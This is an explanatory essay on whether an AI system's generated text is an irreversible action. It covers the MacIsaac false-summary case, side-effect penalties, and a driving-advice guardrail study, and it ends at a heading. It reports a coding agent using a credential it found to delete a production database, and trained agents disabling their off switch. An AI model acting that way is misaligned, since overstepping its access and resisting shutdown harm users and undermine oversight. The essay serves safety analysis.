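# Whether Generated Text Is an Irreversible Action

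## What reversing an action means, and what happens to a text once it is generated

An action is irreversible if no available further action restores the state that came before it. This matters for AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by using software tools. Developers commonly let an agent read a file without approval but require a person's approval before it does something irreversible. *Parallax* (2026) proposes a design for agent software that follows this reasoning. The system saves a snapshot before it deletes a file or writes to a database, so that it can undo the change. Snapshots can't undo an action's effects on outside systems, so the design calls for human approval of irreversible actions there. Its examples of actions that may be irreversible include sending emails and publishing messages.

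Those examples are texts, and language models produce text. If a sent email is irreversible, a chatbot's reply or an unopened draft might be too, but few researchers have addressed the question directly. The answer depends partly on what "restoring the earlier state" means and partly on what happens to a text after a model generates it.

### One false sentence about Ashley MacIsaac

In December 2025 the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac learned that Google's search engine had displayed an AI-generated summary falsely describing him as a convicted sex offender. According to iNFOnews' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender*, MacIsaac said the claims came from online articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. A text can be generated, delivered to a reader, believed, acted on and passed on to others, and this summary went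 through all five stages.

While the sentence existed only on Google's computers, Google could have deleted it without anyone outside knowing. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) formalize this point in *Revisable by Design*. They divide an agent's state into an epistemic part (its context and accumulated information) and a world part (the changes it has made outside). The epistemic part is data, so software can always cut it back to an earlier point. They treat the computing time already used as a sunk cost and leave it out of the state. They write about agents that use tools, but the reasoning carries over easily to a search summary that no one has seen.

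Then the summary appeared on someone's screen. Lawyers call this publication if the reader is not the person the statement is about. Google could still replace the text, and its spokesperson said that these summaries change frequently. A replacement protects people who have not looked yet, but it doesn't help anyone who read the earlier version and closed the page.

Some of those readers were organisers at the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax, where MacIsaac was due to play on December 19. They believed what they read. According to MacIsaac's account in Mixmag's *Canadian artist's gig cancelled after AI wrongly identifies him*, the chief cited his "past criminal convictions" as the reason for turning him away. Philosophers of language call such a belief a perlocutionary effect, something an utterance causes in its audience, as opposed to an illocutionary effect, such as the duty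 that a promise creates. A correction could still work at this stage, but only if it reached the readers and they accepted it over what they had already seen. The First Nation did accept it, apologising publicly and saying that it had acted on incorrect information.

By then the organisers had cancelled the concert. They could have reinstated it until the evening of December 19, but MacIsaac heard about the summary only that week, so they had a few days at most. After that, nobody could restore the concert. MacIsaac said he looked forward to rescheduling, but that would be a different concert.

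He would not set a date, though, because he doubted that accurate information could spread within a week. "It's seen so many shares," he said. Each share is a copy that Google, the First Nation and MacIsaac cannot withdraw, and people who see it may never learn of the apology. MacIsaac later sued Google for $1.5 million. Irish Examiner's *Canadian fiddler sues Google* reports that his claim included liability for "foreseeable republication". No court will rule on that in his case because he filed a notice of discontinuance on July 29, 2026, as Powless (2026) reports in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*.

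With each stage, undoing what had happened would have required more people's help. At first, Google could have done it alone. Later it would have needed its readers, then the concert's organisers and a free date, and finally an unknown number of strangers.

### Restoring and making up for

In computer science research on planning, an action *a* that leads from state *s* to state *s′* is reversible if some sequence of further actions leads from *s′* back to *s*. *POLAR* (2026) starts from this definition. Later work has treated reversibility as a matter of degree, and relative reachability, a measure from reinforcement learning, captures how much harder an action makes it to reach states that were reachable before. But even the yes-or-no definition depends on which further actions are available and on what *s* includes. The programmer specifies both in a planning problem, but nobody has specified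 them for generated text.

Compensation is a further action, such as a refund, that makes up for an effect without restoring the earlier state. Zhai and colleagues call an action compensable if it has no exact inverse but some follow-up leaves the world acceptable, as when a correction follows a mistaken email. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a proposal for agents that operate ordinary applications, gives the similar example of a cancellation message sent after an erroneous notification. When a user rolls a task back, the software uses its record of the agent's actions to plan such follow-ups. It marks the effects for which it has no automatic compensation, to prevent an "illusion of complete reversibility". The apology to MacIsaac was compensation, and a new concert would be too.

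Researchers in this field use the word "irreversible" in two ways. Zhai and colleagues reserve it for actions that have no compensation at an acceptable cost, so they don't count sending an email as irreversible. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, says flatly that it is. They don't disagree about the facts, since Zhai and colleagues also write that no planner can unsend a delivered email. The stricter usage, in which an email is irreversible even if a good correction may compensate for it, seems better for thinking about text. Almost every remedy for a text that someone has read is another text, such as a correction, a retraction or an apology. If a remedy counted as a reversal merely because it exists, we would call text reversible without checking how well the remedies work.

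### Who does the undoing, and to what

In April 2026 a coding agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, deleted the company's production database. The agent had found an access credential on the user's machine and used it to send one command to Railway, which hosted the data. According to Railway's account, given by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a deletion sent through the API took effect immediately, with no option to undo it, while the same deletion made on the dashboard could be cancelled for 48 hours. PocketOS's founder at first understood from Railway that the data could not be recovered, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway, which keeps offsite disaster backups, later recovered it.

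The deletion was reversible for Railway, but not for the agent or for the founder, who could only wait. Metere defines an effect as irreversible when the software running the agent "cannot, alone," restore the prior state. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) similarly requires that, for an action to be reversible, the party that acts must already be able to write the old state back without another person's intervention. By either test the PocketOS deletion was irreversible even though the data came back. That sounds odd, but it is probably right for a safety rule, because an agent should not count on a recovery that somebody else may not carry out.

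Whether an action has been reversed depends just as much on what counts as the state. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records an outage of 30 hours. Railway restored the contents of the database, but nobody restored the 30 hours of business at the rental companies, so the deletion was reversed only if the state excludes that business. In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) cover this situation in their software for running agents, where an effect is "agent-reversible" if the system can restore the agent's own state even though others may already have seen what happened.

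A narrow description of the state can also make an undo look better than it is. Waghmare and Sufi tested recovery procedures on small databases and found that removing a table an agent had created could also remove a row someone else had since added. This returned the database to exactly how it looked before the agent acted, but lost the other person's work.

In MacIsaac's case, Google could restore the search page but not the opinion the organisers had held of him the week before. The same summary can therefore truthfully be called both reversible and irreversible. Neither description means much until the speaker says who would reverse it and what they would have to restore.

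### Reversibility is not severity

Many irreversible effects are trivial. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent's tool created a table with automatically numbered rows in SQLite, a common database program. Dropping the table left behind an empty internal table that SQLite uses for the numbering. When the drop command is the only way to undo the change, that leftover is permanent, but no one will miss the earlier state. Similarly, a user cannot unsee a chatbot's misspelling of their name, but the misspelling does not matter.

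The PocketOS deletion is the opposite case. It removed data that a company and its customers depended on, and Railway restored the data.

Waghmare and Sufi say that they do not offer reversibility as a replacement for judging severity, while the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models counts a harm's reversibility as one part of its severity. The two positions are compatible, because permanence can make a serious harm worse without making a trivial one serious. So even if every delivered sentence turns out to be irreversible, it would not follow that a person should approve each one. Metere warns that people who must approve every irreversible call soon do so without looking, and a chatbot generates far more sentences than an agent makes risky calls.

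### Where text becomes an action

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each possible next token is. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The model does nothing more than this, whether the result is a poem or an order to delete a database. The program around it, called the harness, does everything else. Eisenach and colleagues define the harness as the software that turns a model's requests into effects.

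The tokens are a chat reply if the harness displays them to a user, and a tool call if it recognises them as a request in an agreed format and runs it. Metere describes how a request is processed before it runs. The model outputs structured text that names an operation and its arguments. A gate, which is a check that an output must pass before it takes effect, looks up the type of operation and applies a policy. If the policy allows the operation, the software carries it out. Otherwise the request is only logged.

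Abdelwahab's post about PocketOS demonstrates this. It prints the command that deleted the database, leaving out the credential and part of the identifier. Printing the command in full would not have deleted anything either. The database was deleted when an agent's harness sent the complete command to Railway's servers.

Developers train models to put tool calls in a special format, so a model that produces the format has in some sense selected an action. This is a good reason to study what models select. But the format has an effect only because a program executes the calls written in it, and the same tokens would do nothing if the tool were disconnected.

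A reply can also become an action when a user copies a command from a chat window into a terminal. In L3M, every tool call must carry a permission that the agent cannot forge, but Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that no such permission governs the model's prose to the human or whatever the human then pastes somewhere else.

Designers and users therefore draw the line between text and action outside the model. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades what agents do in banks and similar firms. It rates drafting an email for a person "fully reversible" and notifying a customer "hard to reverse", even though the draft and the notice could have identical wording.

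### Three candidate answers

One could treat all text as an irreversible action from the moment it is generated. The best reason is that whoever runs the model has full control over a text only before it leaves the system, and cannot know in advance which sentence a reader will believe, forward or paste into a terminal. Many chat products display words as the model generates them, which leaves almost no time to discard a bad sentence. On this view, any care that must precede an irreversible action has to come before the text is generated.

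A more relaxed view is that no text counts as irreversible until someone acts on it. A false sentence does most of its harm through a reader, who can first doubt it, check it or ask about it. A phone call to MacIsaac before the cancellation might have saved the concert, and a correction at that stage would have left nearly everything as it was. The ratings for financial services fit this view, since they class drafts and recommendations as fully reversible even though a person reads them. But a community that wrongly believes a man is a sex offender has already damaged his standing, even if it cancels nothing.

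The remaining candidate for the point of irreversibility is delivery to a reader, because the sender can no longer undo the effect alone after that. Waghmare and Sufi come closest to stating this view. They hold that a prior state can be restored exactly only if it was fully recorded, it can be written back, and no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state. They therefore place intended delivery to outsiders in the least recoverable of their five classes, even where the sender can delete the message afterwards. They are writing about agents' tool calls, however, and it is unclear who the outsider is when a user reads a chatbot's answer to their question. An employee who reviews a draft is also a reader, but perhaps delivery should count only when the text goes beyond the people whose job is to catch mistakes.

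Actual cases can help decide when a text should count as irreversible. If a text caused lasting harm although no reader ever acted on it, that would be evidence against the view that a text becomes irreversible only when someone acts on it. If people read and believed a text, and a correction then fully undid its effects, that would be evidence against the view that delivery makes a text irreversible. And if unread text inside a system never causes any loss, the only remaining reason to count all generated text as irreversible is caution. For each case, we need to know when the effect became irreversible, who could have undone it before then, and what effects remained after the correction.

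## Side-effect penalties in reinforcement learning, applied to one sentence

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. Researchers have formulas, written with simulated robots in mind, for how much an action limits which states can be reached later. The formulas need only a list of states and the moves between them, so they can also apply to a listener, with possible beliefs as the states and changes in belief as the moves.

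In one test world from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), an agent must walk to a goal square on a small grid, but a box blocks its way. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for each move. The shortest path pushes the box down into a corner, where the agent can't get it out. A slightly longer path pushes the box to the right, where it stays movable. The reward doesn't depend on where the box ends up, so an agent trained on that reward alone takes the short path. The cornered box is a side effect, a change that the task did not require.

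A designer could add a rule about boxes, but not about everything in a real room, so the researchers subtract a general penalty from the reward. The penalty measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, usually what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. They prefer a penalty to a ban because some tasks need irreversible actions. An agent that makes omelettes has to break eggs, and a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for the eggs while the agent still loses reward for breaking a vase.

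### Counting what an action closes off

The reachability of a state is a discount factor, such as 0.9, raised to the power of the fewest steps the agent needs to reach it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's current state has reachability 1, a state one step away has 0.9, and a state two steps away has 0.81. A state the agent can never reach has reachability 0.

The simplest penalty is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline state, and it fails in the box world. If the agent pushes the box to the right, it can push it back, but it then stands on the other side of the box and cannot restore the exact starting arrangement. The safe path therefore gets the maximum penalty of 1. The short path, which pushes the box into the corner, gets the same penalty, so the agent takes it. The penalty is also the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

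Relative reachability corrects this by looking at every state instead of only the baseline:

penalty = average over all states *s* of max(0, R(baseline; *s*) − R(current; *s*))

Here R(*x*; *s*) is the reachability of *s* from *x*. The penalty is the average loss of reachability. States that become easier to reach count as zero, so they don't offset losses. Krakovna and colleagues work through a world with two vases, each whole or broken, which gives four states. If we ignore the discount, breaking the first vase puts two of the four states out of reach and gives a penalty of 1/2. Breaking both gives a penalty of 3/4. In the box world, pushing the box into a corner makes more states unreachable than pushing it to the right, and an agent with this penalty takes the longer path.

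Attainable utility generalises relative reachability from states to goals. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) give the agent extra goals, each expressed as a reward function, and penalise any change in how well it could pursue each one. Relative reachability is the special case in which each goal is to reach one particular state and only losses count. The goals can be arbitrary. Turner and colleagues drew them at random, and as few as five were enough to make the agent avoid side effects.

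They penalise gains as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage an agent from disabling its off switch. Disabling the switch counts as a gain, since the agent can then pursue more goals than if it let itself be shut down. In their tests, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch.

### Choosing the baseline

If the baseline is the state in which the agent started, the penalty also covers changes the agent didn't cause. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Eaten sushi is a permanent loss compared with the starting state, so an agent with a relative reachability penalty takes the dish off the belt to prevent it.

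The inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the current state with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. A different problem appears when the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting.

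Turner and colleagues therefore introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent is penalized once for each effect and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. The calculation also simulates what follows from acting and from not acting, with the agent idle afterward in both cases, to catch delayed effects such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent sets it on the belt.

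### What one false sentence costs

The following example applies this work to a listener. It is invented, and none of the work was about sentences. A walker asks an assistant whether a footbridge is open. The bridge is closed, but the assistant says it is open, and she believes it.

She can be in three states. She is *unaware* if she has heard nothing about the bridge, *misled* if she believes it is open, and *corrected* if she has learned that it is closed. The false assertion takes her from unaware to misled in one step, and a correction takes her from misled to corrected in another. She can never return to unaware. The discount is 0.9, and the baseline is silence, which would have left her unaware.

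| State | Reachability if the assistant says nothing | Reachability after the false sentence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Misled | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Corrected | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 |

The average loss is 1/3. Running the world forward doesn't change it, since the walker's beliefs stay as they are while nobody speaks.

The entire penalty comes from the first row, and the falsehood of her belief adds nothing to it. The effect became irreversible when she took the sentence in, because neither the assistant nor anyone else could then make her unaware again. A correction leaves her knowing that the bridge is closed, which for most purposes is better than where she began, but it does not restore the earlier state.

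If we merge unaware and corrected into a single state, "does not believe it", a correction returns her to the baseline in one step. The reachability of that state falls from 1 to 0.9, so the penalty, averaged over the two states, is 0.05. This penalty comes only from discounting the step that the correction takes, and without a discount it would be zero.

Finally, if the state leaves out her mind and records only the path, the bridge and her phone, the sentence changes none of them and the penalty is 0. A designer could easily make this omission by accident. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) points out that an agent's state representation and sensors generally determine whether it can observe a side effect. The gridworlds above contain boxes and vases but no beliefs.

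So the same sentence costs 1/3, 0.05 or 0, although nothing about the walker or the bridge differs between the three calculations.

### Is every utterance irreversible?

A finer description of the state might include everything anyone has ever said. Every utterance, even "good morning", would then be irreversible, because nobody can undo the fact that it was spoken.

This is true, but it is hard to base a safety rule on it. Under such a description, silence is irreversible too, because the assistant cannot return to the moment when it could have spoken. And if every possible sentence has the same number of continuations, relative reachability penalizes them all equally, so a greeting receives the same penalty as a false accusation. Plain unreachability had the same fault in the box world, where the agent could not restore the exact starting arrangement whichever way it pushed.

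Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) write in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that in a chaotic environment, where small actions change everything that follows, every action incurs a large penalty. The agent then does nothing, unless the designer lowers the penalty so far that it no longer prevents harmful effects. They think this matters most when the environment is sensitive to typical actions, such as moving, and less when it is sensitive to rare ones, such as firing a weapon. Producing a sentence is one of the most typical actions a chatbot takes.

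The usual advice is to describe the world more coarsely. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent that forecasts demand for an online shop does not need to model each customer separately. But a coarser description does not always make things more reversible. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019) note in *Learning the Arrow of Time* that a pendulum with friction is irreversible partly because its description leaves out the microscopic processes that cause the friction. The designer therefore has to decide which differences between listeners matter, rather than simply choose the finest or coarsest description.

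### A true sentence can cost more

Suppose the assistant had told the walker the truth. She goes straight from unaware to knowing that the bridge is closed, so let the third state cover anyone who knows this, whether or not they were misled first. (The direct route leaves the cost of the false sentence at 1/3, because the third state is now one step away from both unaware and misled.)

The true sentence also puts *unaware* out of reach. If somebody could still mislead her afterwards in one step, she has lost nothing else, and the penalty is 1/3, the same as for the falsehood. If the answer was so convincing that nobody can fool her, *misled* is out of reach as well. The losses are then 1 and 0.9, and the average is 0.63. This is almost twice the penalty for the falsehood, because the formula treats her protection against being deceived as a lost possibility.

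Merging states solves this only if the designer chooses to track the false belief. With the two states "believes the bridge is open" and "does not believe it", the false sentence gets a penalty of 0.05 and the true one gets 0. If the states instead track whether she believes the bridge is *closed*, those penalties are reversed. A designer who doesn't know in advance which of an assistant's sentences will be false has to track the beliefs they produce all alike, so true and false sentences again get the same penalty.

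A second reply is to weight the states by their value. Krakovna and colleagues suggest this as an extension of relative reachability, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback, and Lindner and colleagues argue that any such measure needs a notion of value, since some side effects are neutral or good. Giving *misled* a weight of zero removes the absurd penalty for protecting the walker from deception. But whatever positive weights the other states get, the falsehood is still not penalized more than the truth, because the only state it makes unreachable is *unaware*, and the truth makes that unreachable too.

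That changes if a false belief is harder to correct than ignorance. Suppose the misled walker needs two steps to reach the truth, because the assistant must first explain why it was wrong. The reachability of knowing the truth is then 0.81 for her, against 0.9 if the assistant had said nothing. With all the weight on that state, the penalty is 0.09 for the false sentence and 0 for the true one. If she could never be corrected, the penalty for the false sentence would be 0.9. The weighted penalty therefore gives sensible results to the extent that corrections are slow or fail. That is an empirical question, which psychologists have studied with real readers.

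Reversibility also depends on who does the correcting. Relative reachability assumes the best possible course of action from each state. Rahaman and colleagues instead measure irreversibility relative to a reference policy, usually one that acts at random. Their example is a broken pot, which random handling won't mend but a practitioner of kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing pottery, can. Similarly, the walker may be one step from the truth if she is talking to a patient friend who knows the path, and much further away if her only source is the assistant that misled her.

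The third reply is to count lost options instead of lost states. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) argue that side effects matter because we may later want the agent to do another task in the same environment, such as putting flowers in a vase, which it can't do if it has broken the vase. This looks promising for text, because few future tasks require the walker not to know about a bridge, though a quiz, a surprise party or jury selection might. But the paper draws future tasks uniformly from all possible states, and it proves that in a deterministic environment this gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability. To do better, somebody has to choose which tasks count, which is another way of choosing weights.

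Attainable utility has the same problem. Suppose a single goal gives one point for every step on which the walker knows the truth, again with a discount of 0.9. The goal is worth 10 if she already knows, 9 if she is unaware, because telling her takes a step, and 8.1 if she is misled, because correcting her takes two. If she starts out unaware, the falsehood lowers the goal's value by 0.9 and the truth raises it by 1. Since Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses, the true sentence gets the larger penalty. Penalising only losses would fix this but would bring back the agent that disables its off switch. In their paper on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalising every difference can hinder desirable change, and informing someone who asked seems a clear example.

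### Doing nothing when someone has asked a question

These calculations all used silence as the baseline. In a gridworld, inaction is an action that leaves the agent where it is. An assistant whose task is to answer has no obvious equivalent. It might send an empty reply or a refusal, but a refusal is also text, and the user may draw conclusions from either.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted the attainable utility penalty to language-model agents. Some of their tests were text adventure games in which the agent cannot choose to do nothing, so they used the option with the fewest ethical violations in each situation as the baseline. That makes the baseline a judgment about what is safe. Krakovna and colleagues (2020), by contrast, say that a baseline should represent what happens by default, whether or not that is safe, so that the agent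 isn't penalized for outcomes it didn't cause. They acknowledge that the default is hard to specify when doing nothing isn't possible.

Inaction can also be dangerous. Lindner and colleagues mention a car on a highway, where doing nothing probably means a crash. A person who asks whether two medicines are safe together may also be at risk if they get no answer.

Perhaps the most natural baseline for an assistant is what the user would have believed without it. This changes the walker's results considerably. If she would have seen a sign and learned that the bridge was closed, the true answer has a penalty of 0 and the false one has a penalty of 0.03. But if she would have trusted an old map that shows the bridge as open, repeating the map's mistake has no penalty, while telling her the truth has a penalty of at least 0.03. The reasoning is the same as in the sushi example, where the agent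 was supposed to leave other people's affairs alone. It suits a robot passing a stranger's lunch much better than it suits an assistant that she has asked for help.

The choice of baseline also affects what the assistant does after it has answered. Suppose it gives a true answer, the states are "believes the answer" and "does not believe it", and the baseline is inaction from the start. The assistant earns its reward for answering but receives a penalty of 0.05 at every later step for as long as she believes the answer. It can end the penalty by telling her that the answer was wrong. A baseline can therefore reward a needless correction, just as it can reward putting the vase back on the belt.

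The stepwise baseline removes that incentive, but it also removes the incentive to correct real mistakes. A false sentence incurs a single penalty of 0.05. Correcting it is another change and adds another 0.05, so an assistant that misleads the walker and then corrects itself is penalized twice as much as one that leaves her misled. Krakovna and colleagues describe the same failure in their 2020 paper, with an example in which an agent opens a door on its way to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so the penalty gives it no reason to go back and close it.

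With the original three states and inaction from the start as the baseline, a correction doesn't lower the penalty, because the walker can never be unaware again. The penalty stays at 1/3, or rises to 0.63 if she can no longer be fooled. So the fine description never rewards a correction, while the coarse one rewards corrections whether or not they are needed.

In a summary for the Alignment Newsletter, Flo describes the problem as a trade-off between penalising delayed effects and avoiding offsetting. One proposed solution is to reward the agent only while the task remains done. An assistant would then receive its reward for as long as the walker is correctly informed, and would lose it by retracting a true answer. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects. They add that an agent that keeps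 receiving reward after finishing its task has a reason to avoid being switched off. Text poses a further difficulty because somebody has to find out what the walker believes.

### Beliefs as part of the problem

*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) comes closest to treating a sentence as something with side effects. It defines an epistemic side effect as a change in someone's knowledge or beliefs that the agent's objective did not specify. One such effect is a false belief, which an AI system can cause by directly communicating misinformation. Others are ignorance, as when a robot moves things to unknown places, and harmful true beliefs. In one example, a virtual assistant truthfully tells a man that the mall is open, and he goes there during a pandemic and gets infected.

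*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) proposes rewarding an agent according to the returns that others can expect in future, rather than the agent's own options. Klassen and colleagues extend this method to a person who sees only part of what is going on, so that what she has observed affects how well she will do.

They tested the modified reward in a simulated kitchen. A robot took utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another to cook a meal, and a person who couldn't see inside closed cupboards came in later to look for either the utensils or the dishes. A robot with an ordinary reward put everything away in the nearest cupboard. The person lost 7 points searching for the dishes, and in a version where she would check only one cupboard, she never finished her task. The robot with the modified reward gave up 4 points of its own to put each item back where she expected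 it.

In another test, the robot's quickest route knocked over a "Wet Floor" sign. The person then assumed the floor was dry, slipped and lost 10 points. In a third, the robot could leave a cupboard open, exposing expired food. The person would correctly believe that there was food, eat it and lose 8 points. The modified robot walked around the sign and closed the cupboard. The robot said nothing in any of these tests, so applying the results to sentences is an extrapolation, but a small one, since knocking over a sign misleads people much as a false statement does.

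For the walker, this method ranks the true sentence above the false one without any special choice of states, because the false sentence sends her to a closed bridge and the true one saves her the trip. Her ignorance has no value in itself. Under a variant that gives the robot no credit for improving on the person's starting position, the true sentence would receive neither a bonus nor a penalty.

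The method does this by leaving reversibility out. In these experiments the robot finishes acting before the person begins, so nobody can correct anything, and the modified reward measures harm, because it depends only on how well off the person is likely to be. Klassen and colleagues also acknowledge that the method has no direct way to penalise false beliefs, because a belief that never affects what the person does leaves her return unchanged. If the walker goes home by another route, her mistake about the bridge doesn't change her return. The method would also miss most of the damage to Ashley MacIsaac if it counted only the returns of the people who read the summary, because he was the one harmed. Klassen and colleagues recognise that a realistic setting would involve many people with conflicting objectives.

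They note that simply keeping a person's beliefs stable may be undesirable if the world is changing. They would rather have a model that represents beliefs explicitly, including how people forget things, hold conflicting views and fail to draw conclusions. They suggest that a sufficiently advanced language model might be able to predict what someone would believe in a given situation.

Later safety work on language models has sometimes used reachability for a different purpose. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) defines the state as the model's internal representation of the text so far. The method is designed to detect prompts and partial replies from which a harmful completion is inevitable. This can help stop a bad sentence while the model is still generating it, when the software can discard it without loss. But the state does not include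 the reader's beliefs, so the method does not measure what it would take to undo the sentence once she has read it.

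## The driving-advice experiment: a guardrail that treats text as an action

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026) simulated a language model that can influence a car only by giving the driver a sentence of advice before each turn. They used the simulation to test a guardrail, which is software that checks a model's output and can change it before it takes effect. Their guardrail evaluates each sentence by where the car is likely to end up, whereas most guardrails evaluate the wording. They don't ask whether a sentence can be an irreversible action, but their method gives a fairly exact answer for this case.

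### From a sentence to a turn of the wheel

The simulated car moves along a track at a constant 10 metres per second, with two round obstacles in its way. It can go left, right or straight ahead. Every half-second the model receives a written description of the car's position and surroundings.

Pandya and colleagues describe this as a control problem. The world state is the car's position and heading, though in other settings it could include facts about the user, such as how much risk they tolerate. The AI's action is a sequence of tokens up to a fixed length. In one version of the test, software converts the text into a physical action, so the answer "steer left" turns the wheel. In the advice version, a driver with the same information reads the text and chooses how to steer. The car then moves 5 metres and the cycle repeats.

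A command and advice therefore play the same mathematical role and differ only in who or what carries them out. During training, each token counts as an action, but only the token that ends the sentence advances the simulation to the next physical step. Words that the guardrail discards before then never affect the car. Once the sentence ends, the driver reads it and steers within a single step, so the experiment can't separate the effect of believing a sentence from the effect of acting on it.

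The failure set contains the states that must never occur, which here are those where the car has hit an obstacle or left the track. A margin function gives the distance to the nearest such state and is negative inside the failure set. Neither definition refers to language, so a rude or false sentence is acceptable if the car stays on the track and hits nothing.

### When failure becomes unavoidable

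A state belongs to the safe set if some policy, meaning a rule for choosing outputs, would keep the system out of the failure set from then on. Pandya and colleagues define it with a value function:

V(state) = max over policies of (min over future times of the margin)

The inner part is the closest the system ever comes to failure under a given policy, and V is that value for the best policy. If V is negative, the AI can't prevent failure, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

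In another of their tests, a shopping agent had to bring a seven-item cart worth $469.89 under a $50 budget by removing at most five items. An unguarded Llama model first removed items costing $68.50 and $23.95. At that point it could still have finished at $31.46 by keeping the two cheapest items, which cost $14.47 and $16.99. Instead, it removed the $14.47 item, which made failure certain because the cheapest pair it could then keep cost $50.99. The agent made its last two removals and checked out with $118.98 in the cart.

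In this framework, an action is irreversible if it leaves the safe set. This is narrower than the usual definition, because being unable to return to an earlier state usually doesn't matter. Relative reachability penalises making the walker aware, but this framework counts that change only if it leads to failure. It also treats failure as final even when somebody could make up for it, for instance by repairing the car or refunding the order.

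We can use the car's turning radius of 12 metres to work out when bad advice becomes irreversible. Suppose the car is heading for the centre of an obstacle with a radius of 10 metres. If it starts a full turn 10 metres from the edge, it clears the obstacle by 1.3 metres. If it starts at 8 metres, it crashes. Now suppose the assistant advises "steer straight" at 10 metres and the driver obeys. About 0.2 seconds later, no steering can prevent the crash. Before then, better advice could still have prevented it, even after the model had generated the words and the driver had read them.

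The policies in the definition are the AI's, so the safe set also depends on the listener. If a driver ignores everything the AI says, the AI may be unable to prevent a crash that the driver could still avoid. Similarly, the agent could not undo the PocketOS deletion, although Railway could.

### Replacing a sentence instead of withholding it

Control engineers already use safety filters between a controller and a machine. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) describes one that examines each control signal in real time and either applies or modifies it. Pandya and colleagues do the same with text. Their monitor scores each candidate output as the smaller of the margin after the next step and the value V of the state that follows. If the score is positive, failure is still avoidable and the output goes through. Otherwise, a fallback policy supplies a different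 output. They trained one small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to be both the monitor and the fallback policy by having it try outputs in the simulator and learn from where the car went.

Most guardrails would refuse at this point, but refusing doesn't stop a moving car. In the direct-driving test, Pandya and colleagues included a version of Llama Guard, Meta's filter model, that they had retrained for driving and that could only refuse. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because each refusal ended the simulation before the crash. They call this a way to "cheat", since nobody can halt a real car like that. The car reached the goal no more often than without a guardrail.

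They then let the same monitor hand control to a fallback. Success rates barely improved, even with a fallback that had done almost as well as the best available one when each steered all the time. The monitor had learned to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash, and by then it was often too late to steer away. A useful monitor has to detect when failure is about to become unavoidable, which can be well before any harm occurs.

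Other researchers have tried to improve on plain refusal. *PsychoSafe* (2026) turns refusals into supportive messages, and *SafeSpec* (2026) generates several possible continuations and keeps the one with the highest safety score. But both methods evaluate the quality of the text rather than what happens to the reader.

### Results with two simulated drivers

The driver in the advice tests was another language model, Llama-3.1-8B. One version had no special instructions, and the other was told to heed only advice that sounded very urgent. In the first pair of tests, the guardrail gave advice at every step and was compared with the same small model before its safety training. In the second pair, it gave advice only when its monitor gave the driver's intended steering a low score, and the comparison was with a driver that received no advice.

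| Test | Driver | Reached the goal without the guardrail | Reached the goal with it | Steps with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice at every step | Ordinary | 82.4% | 84.9% | All |
| Advice at every step | Heeds only urgent advice | 42.9% | 53.3% | All |
| Advice when needed | Ordinary | 44.9% | 64.2% | 62.1% |
| Advice when needed | Heeds only urgent advice | 26.4% | 41.6% | 72.4% |

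The guardrail's prompt included the correct manoeuvre, supplied by a program with full access to the simulation, so the guardrail did not have to work out where to steer. The test therefore measures how well a model can get a driver to make that manoeuvre, and an untrained model could already do this with the ordinary driver. The gains in the second pair are larger, but they come partly from having an adviser at all. The untrained model got more ordinary drivers to the goal when it spoke at every step than the guardrail did when it spoke only as needed.

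The stubborn driver deliberately picks a different manoeuvre if advice doesn't sound urgent, so a calm and correct "steer left" makes the car go right. A filter that looked only at the wording would find nothing wrong with that sentence. The guardrail adapted its advice to the driver. In one run it told the ordinary driver that steering left would lead towards the goal, and in another it warned the stubborn driver of danger and wrote "please steer RIGHT immediately". This is good evidence for judging sentences by their outcomes. But the prompt specified what kind of driver the guardrail was advising, and 46.5% of the stubborn driver's runs still failed when the guardrail gave advice at every step.

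### How the simulation differs from real advice

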